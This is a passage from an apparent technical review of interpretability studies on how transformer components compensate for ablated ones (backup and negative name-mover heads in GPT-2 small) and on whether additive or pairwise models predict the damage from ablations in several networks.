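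The backups' response grew step by step as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers, starting with the one whose removal alone did the most damage.

| Name movers removed | Increase in length of backups' output | Average damage from removing one backup | Same for random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 3.1% | 0.059 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 8.2% | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 15.0% | 0.102 | 0.009 |

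The backups also compensate for each other more once the name movers are removed. The damage from removing each backup separately then adds up to 0.82 (8 × 0.102), but removing all eight together does 1.02 of damage. While the name movers are present, removing all eight together does slightly less damage than the sum of the separate removals.

When Gong and colleagues weakened all three name movers by a quarter at a time, the average damage from removing one backup rose in almost equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.104. The margin fell by 0.08 in the first step and by 0.06, 0.04 and 0.04 in the next three. If each step removed a quarter of the 2.52 logits, or 0.63, the network restored between 0.55 and 0.59 every time. Averaged over sentences, the repair was close to proportional to the weakening, with no sign of a reserve that starts working only when the last name mover fails.

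### Compensation outside the list

Removing all eleven heads leaves a margin of 1.27 logits, and the model still prefers the right name in 71% of sentences. Other heads must therefore contribute, and several results suggest that some of them compensate.

Gong and colleagues froze the eight heads that ranked highest in conditional co-ablation, their search for heads whose effects grow. This caused a drop of 0.90 logits, larger than the drop from freezing the known backups, although only four of the eight heads were among those backups.

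They also tested whether a circuit responds to damage as the full model does. They mean-ablated all the heads outside the circuit, then removed the name movers and compared the resulting drop in margin with the full model's drop. With no backups in the circuit, the two drops differed by 0.47 logits. Adding the known backups reduced the gap to 0.30, and adding the eight highest-ranked heads reduced it to 0.24. But the smallest gap, 0.18, came from adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal, whether or not those effects had grown. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the added heads are backups.

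Gong and colleagues took a third approach, choosing heads without using knockouts. They searched the intact model for heads that attend to the right name and have weights suited to copying it. The three that contributed most to the margin were the known name movers. Another five contributed little, and these were three known backups and heads 11.1 and 11.6. When the researchers removed the name movers and froze these five heads, they measured a repair of 0.51 logits, compared with 0.13 for control heads from the same layers with similar effects in the intact model.

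### Two kinds of backup

The group results don't show which of the eight heads respond. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head separately on 1,000 sentence pairs, ablating heads by replacing their outputs with those from a sentence about unrelated names. They ablated each backup head once with the three name movers intact and once with all three ablated. Negative damage means that ablating the head raises the margin.

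| Head | Damage with name movers | Damage without them | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 |
| 10.2 | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.26 |
| 10.6 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| 11.9 | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| 9.7 | +0.34 | +0.36 | +0.03 |
| 10.1 | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| 9.0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10.10 | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.02 |

Heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for about four-fifths of the total interaction. Head 11.2 changes from harmful to helpful when the name movers are ablated. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, at the bottom of the table, have nearly the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, as expected if their contributions add.

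Heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't respond to the name movers, so their interactions with the name movers show how large an interaction can be without a response. The interaction between 9.7 and name mover 9.9 alone was +0.04. An interaction of that size is therefore weak evidence that another head is responding, but the interactions of 10.2 and 11.2 are far larger.

Surprisingly, the four heads that most resemble name movers mostly don't respond to the ablation. Only one of them, 10.6, has an interaction clearly above 0.04. The two heads that respond most strongly copy both names or the wrong one. McDougall and colleagues found that backups attend less to a name the name movers are already copying, which could explain 10.2's response. Its attention to the right name would recover after the ablation, and its contribution to the margin would grow.

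The response of 11.2 also depends on which name movers are missing. Its interaction was +0.01 with 9.9 alone and +0.60 with all three. It might respond mainly to the loss of 9.6 or 10.0, or only when little of the combined signal remains. Removing each name mover separately, and then in pairs, would help distinguish these explanations.

Not all the name movers look important when removed alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating 9.9 lowered the margin by 0.29 logits and ablating 10.0 lowered it by 0.38, but ablating 9.6 raised it by 0.47. Since 9.6 writes the right name, the rest of the network must have more than compensated for its removal. Aghilar and colleagues likewise found that 9.6 can make the prediction worse, depending on which other heads are active.

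### The largest compensator normally lowers the margin

Head 10.7, a negative name mover, responds more to the loss of the name movers than any backup head does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating it raises the margin by 1.25 logits in the intact model but lowers it by 0.27 when the name movers have also been ablated. The interaction is +1.52, more than the eight backups' interactions combined (+1.06). Like the partial eraser, head 10.7 compensates mostly by no longer lowering the margin, though it also ends up raising it slightly.

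Ahmad and colleagues reached the same result with their dose method. They weakened and reversed the signal of heads 9.6 and 9.9 on 300 pairs of sentences that differed only in which person had which name. Seven of the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11 were counterweights. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, −0.89, which means that its contribution rose by 0.89 logits when the signal went from intact to neutral. The next steepest slope was −0.13, for head 11.2.

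The other negative name mover, 11.10, was the only one of the ten whose response was clearly curved. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it reads the name movers' signal largely through 10.7. When they dosed 10.7 along with 9.6 and 9.9, 11.10's response became almost straight and its slope nearly quadrupled. When 10.7 was free to respond, it masked most of 11.10's response, just as a second backup can mask the first one's compensation.

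An attention head's query weights determine what it looks for, and two other sets of weights label tokens and copy information from them. Across the ten heads, Ahmad and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.82 between how steep the slope is and how well a head's query weights align with what 9.6 and 9.9 write. The correlations for the other two sets of weights were weak and negative. The signal therefore seems to reach the later heads through their query weights and change where they attend, but ten heads are too few to predict the size of a response from the weights.

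The negative name movers also depend on the S-inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive interactions in all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 reduced the harm done by 10.7 from 1.25 to 0.62 logits and the harm done by 11.10 from 0.83 to 0.41. This is probably because the negative name movers rely on the same steering to find the right name before they suppress it.

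Head 10.7 masks part of the effect of ablating 8.6. Ablating 8.6 causes a loss of 1.21 logits while 10.7 is present and 1.84 after 10.7 is gone. Head 10.7 never does 8.6's job of steering attention, so it is not a backup for 8.6, although someone who saw only the interaction of +0.63 might call it one.

### Heads that depend on one another

Earlier in the circuit, the interactions have the opposite sign. The four S-inhibition heads receive their information from nine heads that detect repeated names or help detect them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions in all 36 pairs between the two groups, from −0.004 to −0.503, as expected for heads connected in a chain.

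The strongest interaction is between the S-inhibition head 8.6 and the induction head 5.5. Removing 5.5 causes a drop of 1.08 logits when 8.6 is present and 0.58 when 8.6 has already been removed. In a linear chain, this would mean that almost half of the effect of 5.5 passes through 8.6. The interactions of 5.5 with all four S-inhibition heads add up to −1.01, so nearly all of its effect would pass through these four heads.

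This calculation isn't exact for every head. For induction head 6.9, the four interactions add up to −0.52, which is larger in magnitude than its total effect of 0.44, so some of the loss must be counted more than once. The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, so part of the signal may pass through two of them in turn.

### Why removing every head does less damage

Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the margin by 4.75 logits when they ablated the circuit's 26 heads but, surprisingly, by only 3.68 logits when they ablated all 144 heads in the model.

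The replacement method explains the smaller figure. If every head's output comes from a sentence about other people, no information about Mary or John can reach the last token, because only attention heads carry information between tokens. The margin between the two names should then average about zero, so a loss of 3.68 is roughly the whole intact margin. This agrees with the average margin of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on similar sentences.

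Removing only the circuit pushes the logit difference between the correct and wrong names below zero. The other 118 heads still receive the original sentence and now push the output about 1.08 logits towards the wrong name. This may be because the wrong name occurs twice, so heads that repeat names from the text would boost it more, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not test this.

With the circuit intact, the same 118 heads add 1.44 logits to the right name. The interaction between these heads and the circuit is therefore −2.52, even though several heads in the circuit have positive interactions. A single interaction for two large groups can fail to show compensation within either group. The circuit doesn't account for all of the 4.75 logits, because 1.08 of them come from the harm that the 118 heads do in its absence.

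### Comparing the studies head by head

The next table compares two estimates of how much each head's effect changes. The first is the head's interaction with all three name movers. The second is the change that the fitted slope predicts when heads 9.6 and 9.9 go from intact to neutral.

| Head | Interaction, Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Change at neutral dose, Ahmad and colleagues | Best description |
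|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | +1.52 | +0.89 | Compensator, mainly by opposing less |
| 11.2 | +0.60 | +0.13 | Compensator |
| 10.2 | +0.26 | +0.08 | Compensator |
| 11.9 | +0.07 | +0.02 | Weak compensator |
| 10.6 | +0.10 | +0.01 | Unclear |
| 10.10 | −0.02 | +0.02 | Voter, or nearly so |
| 10.1 | +0.02 | 0.00 | Voter |
| 9.7 | +0.03 | Cannot respond | Voter |
| 9.0 | +0.01 | Cannot respond | Little effect either way |

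Both studies rank the same three heads highest, in the same order. The results of Gong and colleagues are harder to place in the table because they give individual contributions for only one backup, 10.6, but their group results are compatible with the table. They found that the average damage from removing one backup rose from 0.05 to 0.10 logits when the name movers were missing. In the figures from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the average rises from 0.06 to 0.19 even though three of the eight heads hardly change, so the rise that Gong and colleagues found doesn't show that all eight respond.

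The choice of measure explains some of the remaining disagreement. Conditional co-ablation scores a head by its effect on the whole vocabulary, but Gong and colleagues calculated that for every known backup, less than 1% of this effect lies along the difference between the two names. A head can therefore rank high by changing the scores of many other words while its effect on the margin stays the same. This could be why their method finds most of the known backups, including some that look like voters when measured by the margin.

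The prompts also differ, since Gong and colleagues used one sentence template for most of their tests, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the original study's sentence generator. The intact model's margin was about one logit lower on the single template, so individual effects may also differ in size. But when Gong and colleagues tried two other templates, their ranking identified the known backups almost as well, so the choice of prompts is less likely to explain large disagreements.

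The replacement value probably matters more for the low figures from Ahmad and colleagues. They swapped the two names, so any part of the name movers' output that doesn't depend on which name they copy stayed in place at every dose. A backup that responds to a general sign that some name has been copied would hardly respond to the swap. Zero ablation removes that sign along with the rest of the output. This explanation would fit McDougall and colleagues' evidence that the backups respond to more than the part of the signal that raises the right name's logit, but nobody has compared the replacements on the same heads and sentences.

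The results for head 10.6 depend heavily on these choices. Its direct contribution rose by 0.14 logits after zero ablation of the name movers. When their outputs were replaced with outputs from unrelated sentences, the damage from removing 10.6 rose by 0.10, and with exchanged names it changed by 0.01. Ahmad and colleagues left 10.0 out of their primary set, but the low figure for 10.6 can't reflect a missing response to 10.0, because heads in the same layer can't respond to each other. The omission could help explain the low figure for 11.2, which is in the next layer.

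In the results above, the slopes of heads 10.1, 10.6 and 11.10 were not reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues also analysed the run with the reference convention from their true/false task, and there all ten heads had slopes reliably different from zero. Head 10.1 therefore counts as having either no response or a very small one, depending on the analysis, although its effect is nearly constant in both studies.

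The evidence for compensation is strongest for heads 10.7, 11.2 and 10.2. The clearest voter is 9.7, which can't respond to the name movers and whose removal causes a loss of 0.34 logits. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 also behave like voters, responding only slightly if at all. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are voters with respect to each other, since they share a layer and both write the correct name. The third name mover, 10.0, is not purely a voter, because it contributes slightly more as the other two weaken (Ahmad and colleagues measured a slope of −0.05).

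The roles of heads 10.6, 11.6 and 11.10 remain unclear. Ahmad and colleagues list 11.6 as a backup and measured a slope of −0.06, steeper than those of several backups on the original list. Gong and colleagues also found 11.6 in a search without knockouts, which supports this, but they measured its repair only as part of a group. Freezing each of the three heads alone, and then together with 10.7, would show how much of the margin its response restores. Repeating this with all three replacement methods would show whether the result depends on how the name movers were removed.

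## Do additive predictions hold for larger sets and other models?

Researchers can't test every combination of components in a large network, but they can ablate a random sample of subsets, fit a formula that predicts the damage from ablating any subset, and check its predictions on subsets left out of the fit. If the effects add, the formula needs only one number per component.

### Fitting one number per component

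Suppose ablating A alone costs 1.0 logit, B alone 0.5 and C alone 0.4. A and B have an interaction of +0.6, and C's damage simply adds to theirs. The experimenter, who doesn't know this, measures six of the seven possible ablations and saves the removal of all three for the test. The additive model is

predicted damage = a · x_A + b · x_B + c · x_C

where each x is 1 if the experimenter ablates that component and 0 otherwise. Regression chooses the scores a, b and c that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. At that minimum, the errors on all the subsets that contain a given component cancel out. A is in three of the six subsets, with measured damages of 1.0, 2.1 and 1.4, so the predictions for those subsets must also add up to 4.5. This gives one equation per component:

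- Subsets with A: 3a + b + c = 4.5
- Subsets with B: a + 3b + c = 3.5
- Subsets with C: a + b + 3c = 2.7

The solution is a = 1.18, b = 0.68 and c = 0.28.

| Removed | Measured damage | Additive model | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.18 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 2.1 | 1.86 | 2.1 |
| A and C | 1.4 | 1.46 | 1.4 |
| B and C | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.9 |
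| All three (held out) | 2.5 | 2.14 | 2.5 |

The scores differ from the damage measured by ablating each component alone because the regression spreads the interaction between A and B over all three components. This makes the scores for A and B too high and the score for C too low, even though C doesn't interact with either of them.

The pairwise model adds a term for each pair, such as d · x_A · x_B, which applies only when both components are missing. The evidence for this model is in the last row, where the error falls from 0.36 to 0. The perfect fit in the first six rows is not evidence, because the model's six parameters can fit those six measurements exactly, whatever their values.

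Pair terms don't always improve predictions. In the earlier capped sum of three voters, removing all three causes damage of 2. An additive model fitted to the single and pair ablations predicts 1.2, while a pairwise model fitted to the same ablations predicts 3 because it leaves out the three-way interaction.

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) tested the approach on an artificial system with known interactions. Of its 64 components, two had effects of their own, and two pairs interacted. With 256 measurements, every method without pair terms explained less than half of the variation between held-out subsets. A method with pair terms found both interacting pairs among 2,016 possible pairs using 64 to 72 measurements. In another test, an irrelevant component was ablated in the same fitting subsets as a relevant one, so either could explain the results. Independently chosen held-out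 subsets helped to rule out the irrelevant one.

### What a good prediction leaves open

An additive model's success applies only to the range of damage in the sample. Suppose ten components each write 1 and a later unit passes on at most 6. Removing up to four of them causes no damage, so a model that gives every component a score of zero predicts all those ablations perfectly. It also predicts no damage from removing eight, but that lowers the output by 4 logits.

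Even within the sampled range, accurate additive predictions don't rule out compensation by a component outside the ablated set. If that component restores the same share of every loss, the damage from ablating the set together still equals the sum of the damages from ablating each member alone.

If adding pair terms improves predictions on held-out subsets, then the effects of removing some components depend on which others are missing. This still doesn't show whether the components compensate for each other or add their votes, because the threshold backup and the capped sum of two voters get the same pair term. To tell them apart, the experimenter still has to freeze the surviving components.

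### Image networks

The idea that a network might work like a committee predates research on attention heads. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, 2016) studied image classifiers in which each module adds its output to a running sum, as in a transformer. Since a signal can pass through or skip each module, a network with n modules has 2ⁿ paths from input to output.

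They deleted modules from a trained 54-module network, and single layers from a conventional 15-layer network, which has only one path. Deleting any layer of the conventional network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one module from the 54-module network usually made no noticeable difference, unless the module also reduced the image's resolution. Deleting more modules at random raised the error rate smoothly, to around 20% after ten deletions. Ten deletions leave about one path in a thousand, though the paper says one in a million.

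Veit and colleagues concluded that the paths behave like an ensemble whose members don't depend strongly on each other. But an error rate averaged over many images and random deletions can rise smoothly whether the remaining components simply add their contributions or compensate for the deleted ones, and they didn't predict the damage from deleting any particular subset. The paths also don't contribute separately, because each module applies a nonlinear function to the whole running sum, so a later module can respond to a deletion.

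Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, did predict the results for particular subsets. For each image, their method, COAR, fits an additive model that predicts the margin between the score of the right class and the highest score of a wrong class. In one network with 22,720 filters (small pattern detectors), they ablated a random 5% of the filters at a time and used 100,000 such ablations to fit the additive model's score for each filter. The predictions for new subsets had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured margins, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the damage from ablating each filter alone.

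The second figure is strong evidence against additivity. The same ablation on the same image always gives the same result, so if the effects added, the damage from ablating each filter alone would predict every joint result perfectly. The fitted scores predict better because they measure each filter's average effect when about 1,100 others are already missing.

Even a correlation of 0.65 means that the predictions explain only about 42% of the variation. The rest could come from interactions or from imprecise scores, since each score was based on only about four measurements. In a smaller network, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.70 and 0.68 as the share of ablated filters rose from the 10% used for fitting to 12.5% and 15%. Correlation is also unaffected by errors of scale, so it would still be 1 if every prediction were half the true damage.

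Additive scores can still help choose what to remove. Shah and colleagues used them to pick eight filters whose removal cut accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used a similar method to find important attention heads in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They assumed that the effects of the few important heads roughly add and treated interactions as noise. Removing as few as five of the heads they found lowered scores on the targeted skill by up to 60%. They take this success as support for the assumption, but ranking the right heads highest is much easier than predicting the damage from removing them together.

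### Language models

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) compared additive and pairwise models on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba. In the copying task, the input is a sequence such as "A red, B blue, C green" followed later by another B, so the correct continuation is "blue". The margin compares the logit for "blue" with a kind of average of the logits for the other two colours.

The eight heads in the test each attended to the right value, and ablating any one of them alone lowered the margin. On separate prompts, mean-ablating all eight lowered it by 3.45 logits, compared with 0.17 for matched control heads. Erramilli then measured all 256 combinations of the eight heads, using up to half of the combinations for fitting and the other half for testing, with different prompts for each.

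| Combinations used for fitting | Mean error, additive model | Mean error, pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.202 | 0.045 |
| 64 | 0.157 | 0.039 |
| 128 | 0.121 | 0.040 |

Adding pair terms removed two-thirds of the error in the last row, so the heads' effects depend on one another. But the additive model's error of 0.121 is only 3.5% of the damage from removing all eight heads, which is good enough for many practical purposes. The selection may also have made the set more additive than usual, because it would have excluded dormant backup heads, which cause no damage when removed alone.

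Erramilli's tomography study applied the same comparison to the 13 heads in GPT-2 small that are name movers, backups or negative name movers. Each pair term multiplied the fraction of one group that was missing by the fraction of another group that was missing. Adding the term for name movers and negative name movers reduced the mean error from 0.386 to 0.259 logits, while the term for name movers and backups reduced it only to 0.377.

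Backup may still be important. Removing both whole groups gave an interaction of 1.06 logits, but most random subsets produce a much smaller one. If a subset contains two of the three name movers and two of the eight backups, the product of the fractions removed is 2/3 × 1/4, or a sixth of its full value. There are only two negative name movers, so removing one removes half the group. How much a pair term improves prediction therefore depends on which subsets the experimenter samples.

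All these models predict averages over prompts, and individual prompts can differ greatly from the average. In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli used the fitted models to choose subsets of the same 13 heads that would lower the margin by a target amount. The pairwise model predicted average damage better, but on individual prompts its subsets missed the target by about as much as the additive model's (1.015 and 1.016 logits).

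### Two rows of weights in a DNA model

The most extreme interaction comes from DNABERT-2, a transformer trained to fill in hidden pieces of DNA sequences. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) studied ten unusually active rows of weights in its MLP layers. Each row controls what an MLP writes to one position in the running sum's list of numbers. The damage is the rise in loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer), averaged over 4,453 hidden tokens from the human genome.

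Setting one row to zero raised the loss by 0.022 and setting another to zero raised it by 0.006, but setting both to zero raised it by 2.04. The interaction was therefore 2.01, the amount by which the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects. Halving both rows instead produced an interaction of only 0.05. Both rows are in layer 9, so neither can respond to the removal of the other. The interaction must arise later in the network or in the loss itself.

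The researchers also fitted additive and pairwise models to 78 combinations of the ten rows, used 20 more to tune them and tested them on another 20. They repeated this with 100 random divisions of the same 118 combinations. The pairwise model had the smaller error every time, both for halving rows and for removing them. The result therefore doesn't depend on one lucky division, although the divisions aren't independent experiments because they reuse the same measurements. The pair from layer 9 had the largest pair term for both halving and removal, even though the direct test of that pair was not among the 118 combinations.

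#### Is there a threshold?

The interaction is 38 times as large at full removal as at half. If it were proportional to the product of the two changes, it would be only 4 times as large. The steep rise could come from a backup that fails past a certain point, or the interaction could grow smoothly at an increasing rate. Two levels of removal aren't enough to tell which.

The loss scale can produce a similar rise even when the votes add. Suppose there are two answers, the intact margin is 10, and each row contributes 6 to that margin. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)).

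| Change to the rows | Margin, one row changed | Margin, both rows changed | Interaction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 7 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Removed | 4 | −2 | 2.09 |

The loss hardly changes while the network is nearly certain of the right answer, then rises quickly once the margin approaches zero. However, this example assumes that the network starts out almost certain. Hidden DNA is usually much harder to predict, so the loss scale may not explain the whole rise.

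Normalisation could also explain the result, though Tzanakakis and colleagues did not test this. Suppose each row writes a value of 30 to its own position, and the rest of the running sum has length 3. The total length is √(30² + 30² + 3²) = 42.5. Removing one row reduces it to 30.1, so dividing by the new length makes everything else 1.4 times as large. Halving both rows makes everything else twice as large, and removing both makes it 14 times as large. Either row alone can keep the divisor large, although neither changes its output. To separate these explanations from a real threshold, researchers would need to test many more doses and hold normalisation fixed.

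#### Three rows in one layer

Tzanakakis and colleagues also removed pairs of rows from layer 7 of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model. Removing rows 227, 161 and 749 individually raised the model's loss by 698.9%, 287.2% and 2.2%, respectively.

| Rows removed | Sum of single increases | Joint increase | Interaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986.1% | 866.6% | −119.5 |
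| 227 and 749 | 701.1% | 772.9% | +71.8 |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4% | 2.1% | −287.3 |

In the last pair, removing row 749 almost completely undoes the damage from removing row 161. The joint damage is about equal to the weaker row's damage, the same pattern that suggested a faulty ablation in the jet-tagger study. Tzanakakis and colleagues suspected such a fault, so they repeated the measurements with separate code, checked the intact loss after restoring the weights each time, and got the same figures. A component can therefore be harmful when another is missing even if it is not harmful in the intact network. However, the pattern appeared in only one of the three pairs here, whereas it appeared in every same-layer pair in the jet tagger.

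### What additivity depends on

Four of the comparisons use R², the share of the variation in damage that a model explains on held-out tests. The values aren't strictly comparable, because R² also depends on how much the sampled effects vary.

| Network and components | Intervention | Additive R² | R² with pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 13 heads, *Mechanistic Tomography* | Mean ablation | 0.76 | 0.91 |
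| GPT-2 small, 13 heads, *ObserverBench* | Mean ablation | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| DNABERT-2, ten rows | Halving | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| DNABERT-2, ten rows | Removal | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, eight directions | Steering | 0.983 | 0.984 |

Whether a computation looks additive can depend on which components are chosen. In the tomography study, Erramilli used small transformers compiled from programs that detect an A followed by a B. The additive model was exact when the components included the finished detector. When they included only the detector's inputs in the same network, "the previous token is A" and "this token is B", the additive model explained about half of the variation, and a pair term was needed to explain the rest.

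How well additive predictions hold may also depend on the layer. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) switched off random sets of heads in three groups of layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured its accuracy on history questions. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variation in accuracy in the later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Heads in the same layer can't respond to each other, so the increase isn't evidence that they compensate for one another. Later components or the accuracy scale could have caused it. The interactions still mattered in practice, because a predictive model that included them chose better heads to keep than an additive one.

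Simple models tend to be less reliable when the ablation is more severe. In DNABERT-2, the pairwise model explained less of the variation when the researchers removed rows than when they halved them, which could mean that interactions among three or more rows matter more at full removal. Very large ablations can also run into a limit. If each of two parts destroys 80% of a benefit alone, they can't destroy 160% together, so the joint damage has to be subadditive whatever the mechanism. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that in Pythia-2.8B, the group of heads that contains the five induction heads has 443 of the network's 1,024 heads. Ablating a control set of the same size from the same layers, which shared about half its heads with that group, destroyed 90.5% of the measured benefit from repetition.

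In the steering experiment, at the other extreme, Erramilli pushed the network's internal state along eight directions related to harmful requests and measured the change in its preference for refusing. Adding pair terms did not detectably improve the predictions. But the reported error and R² imply that the effects had a standard deviation of only about 0.04 on a log-probability scale, and over such a short range even a strongly curved response is nearly straight.

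The two Qwen experiments differ in the components, the type of intervention and the size of the effects as well as the task, and one used the base network while the other used a version trained to follow instructions. They therefore don't establish that copying involves interactions and refusing does not. To isolate the effect of the task, researchers would have to remove the same heads from the same network on both tasks and compare ablations that do similar amounts of damage.
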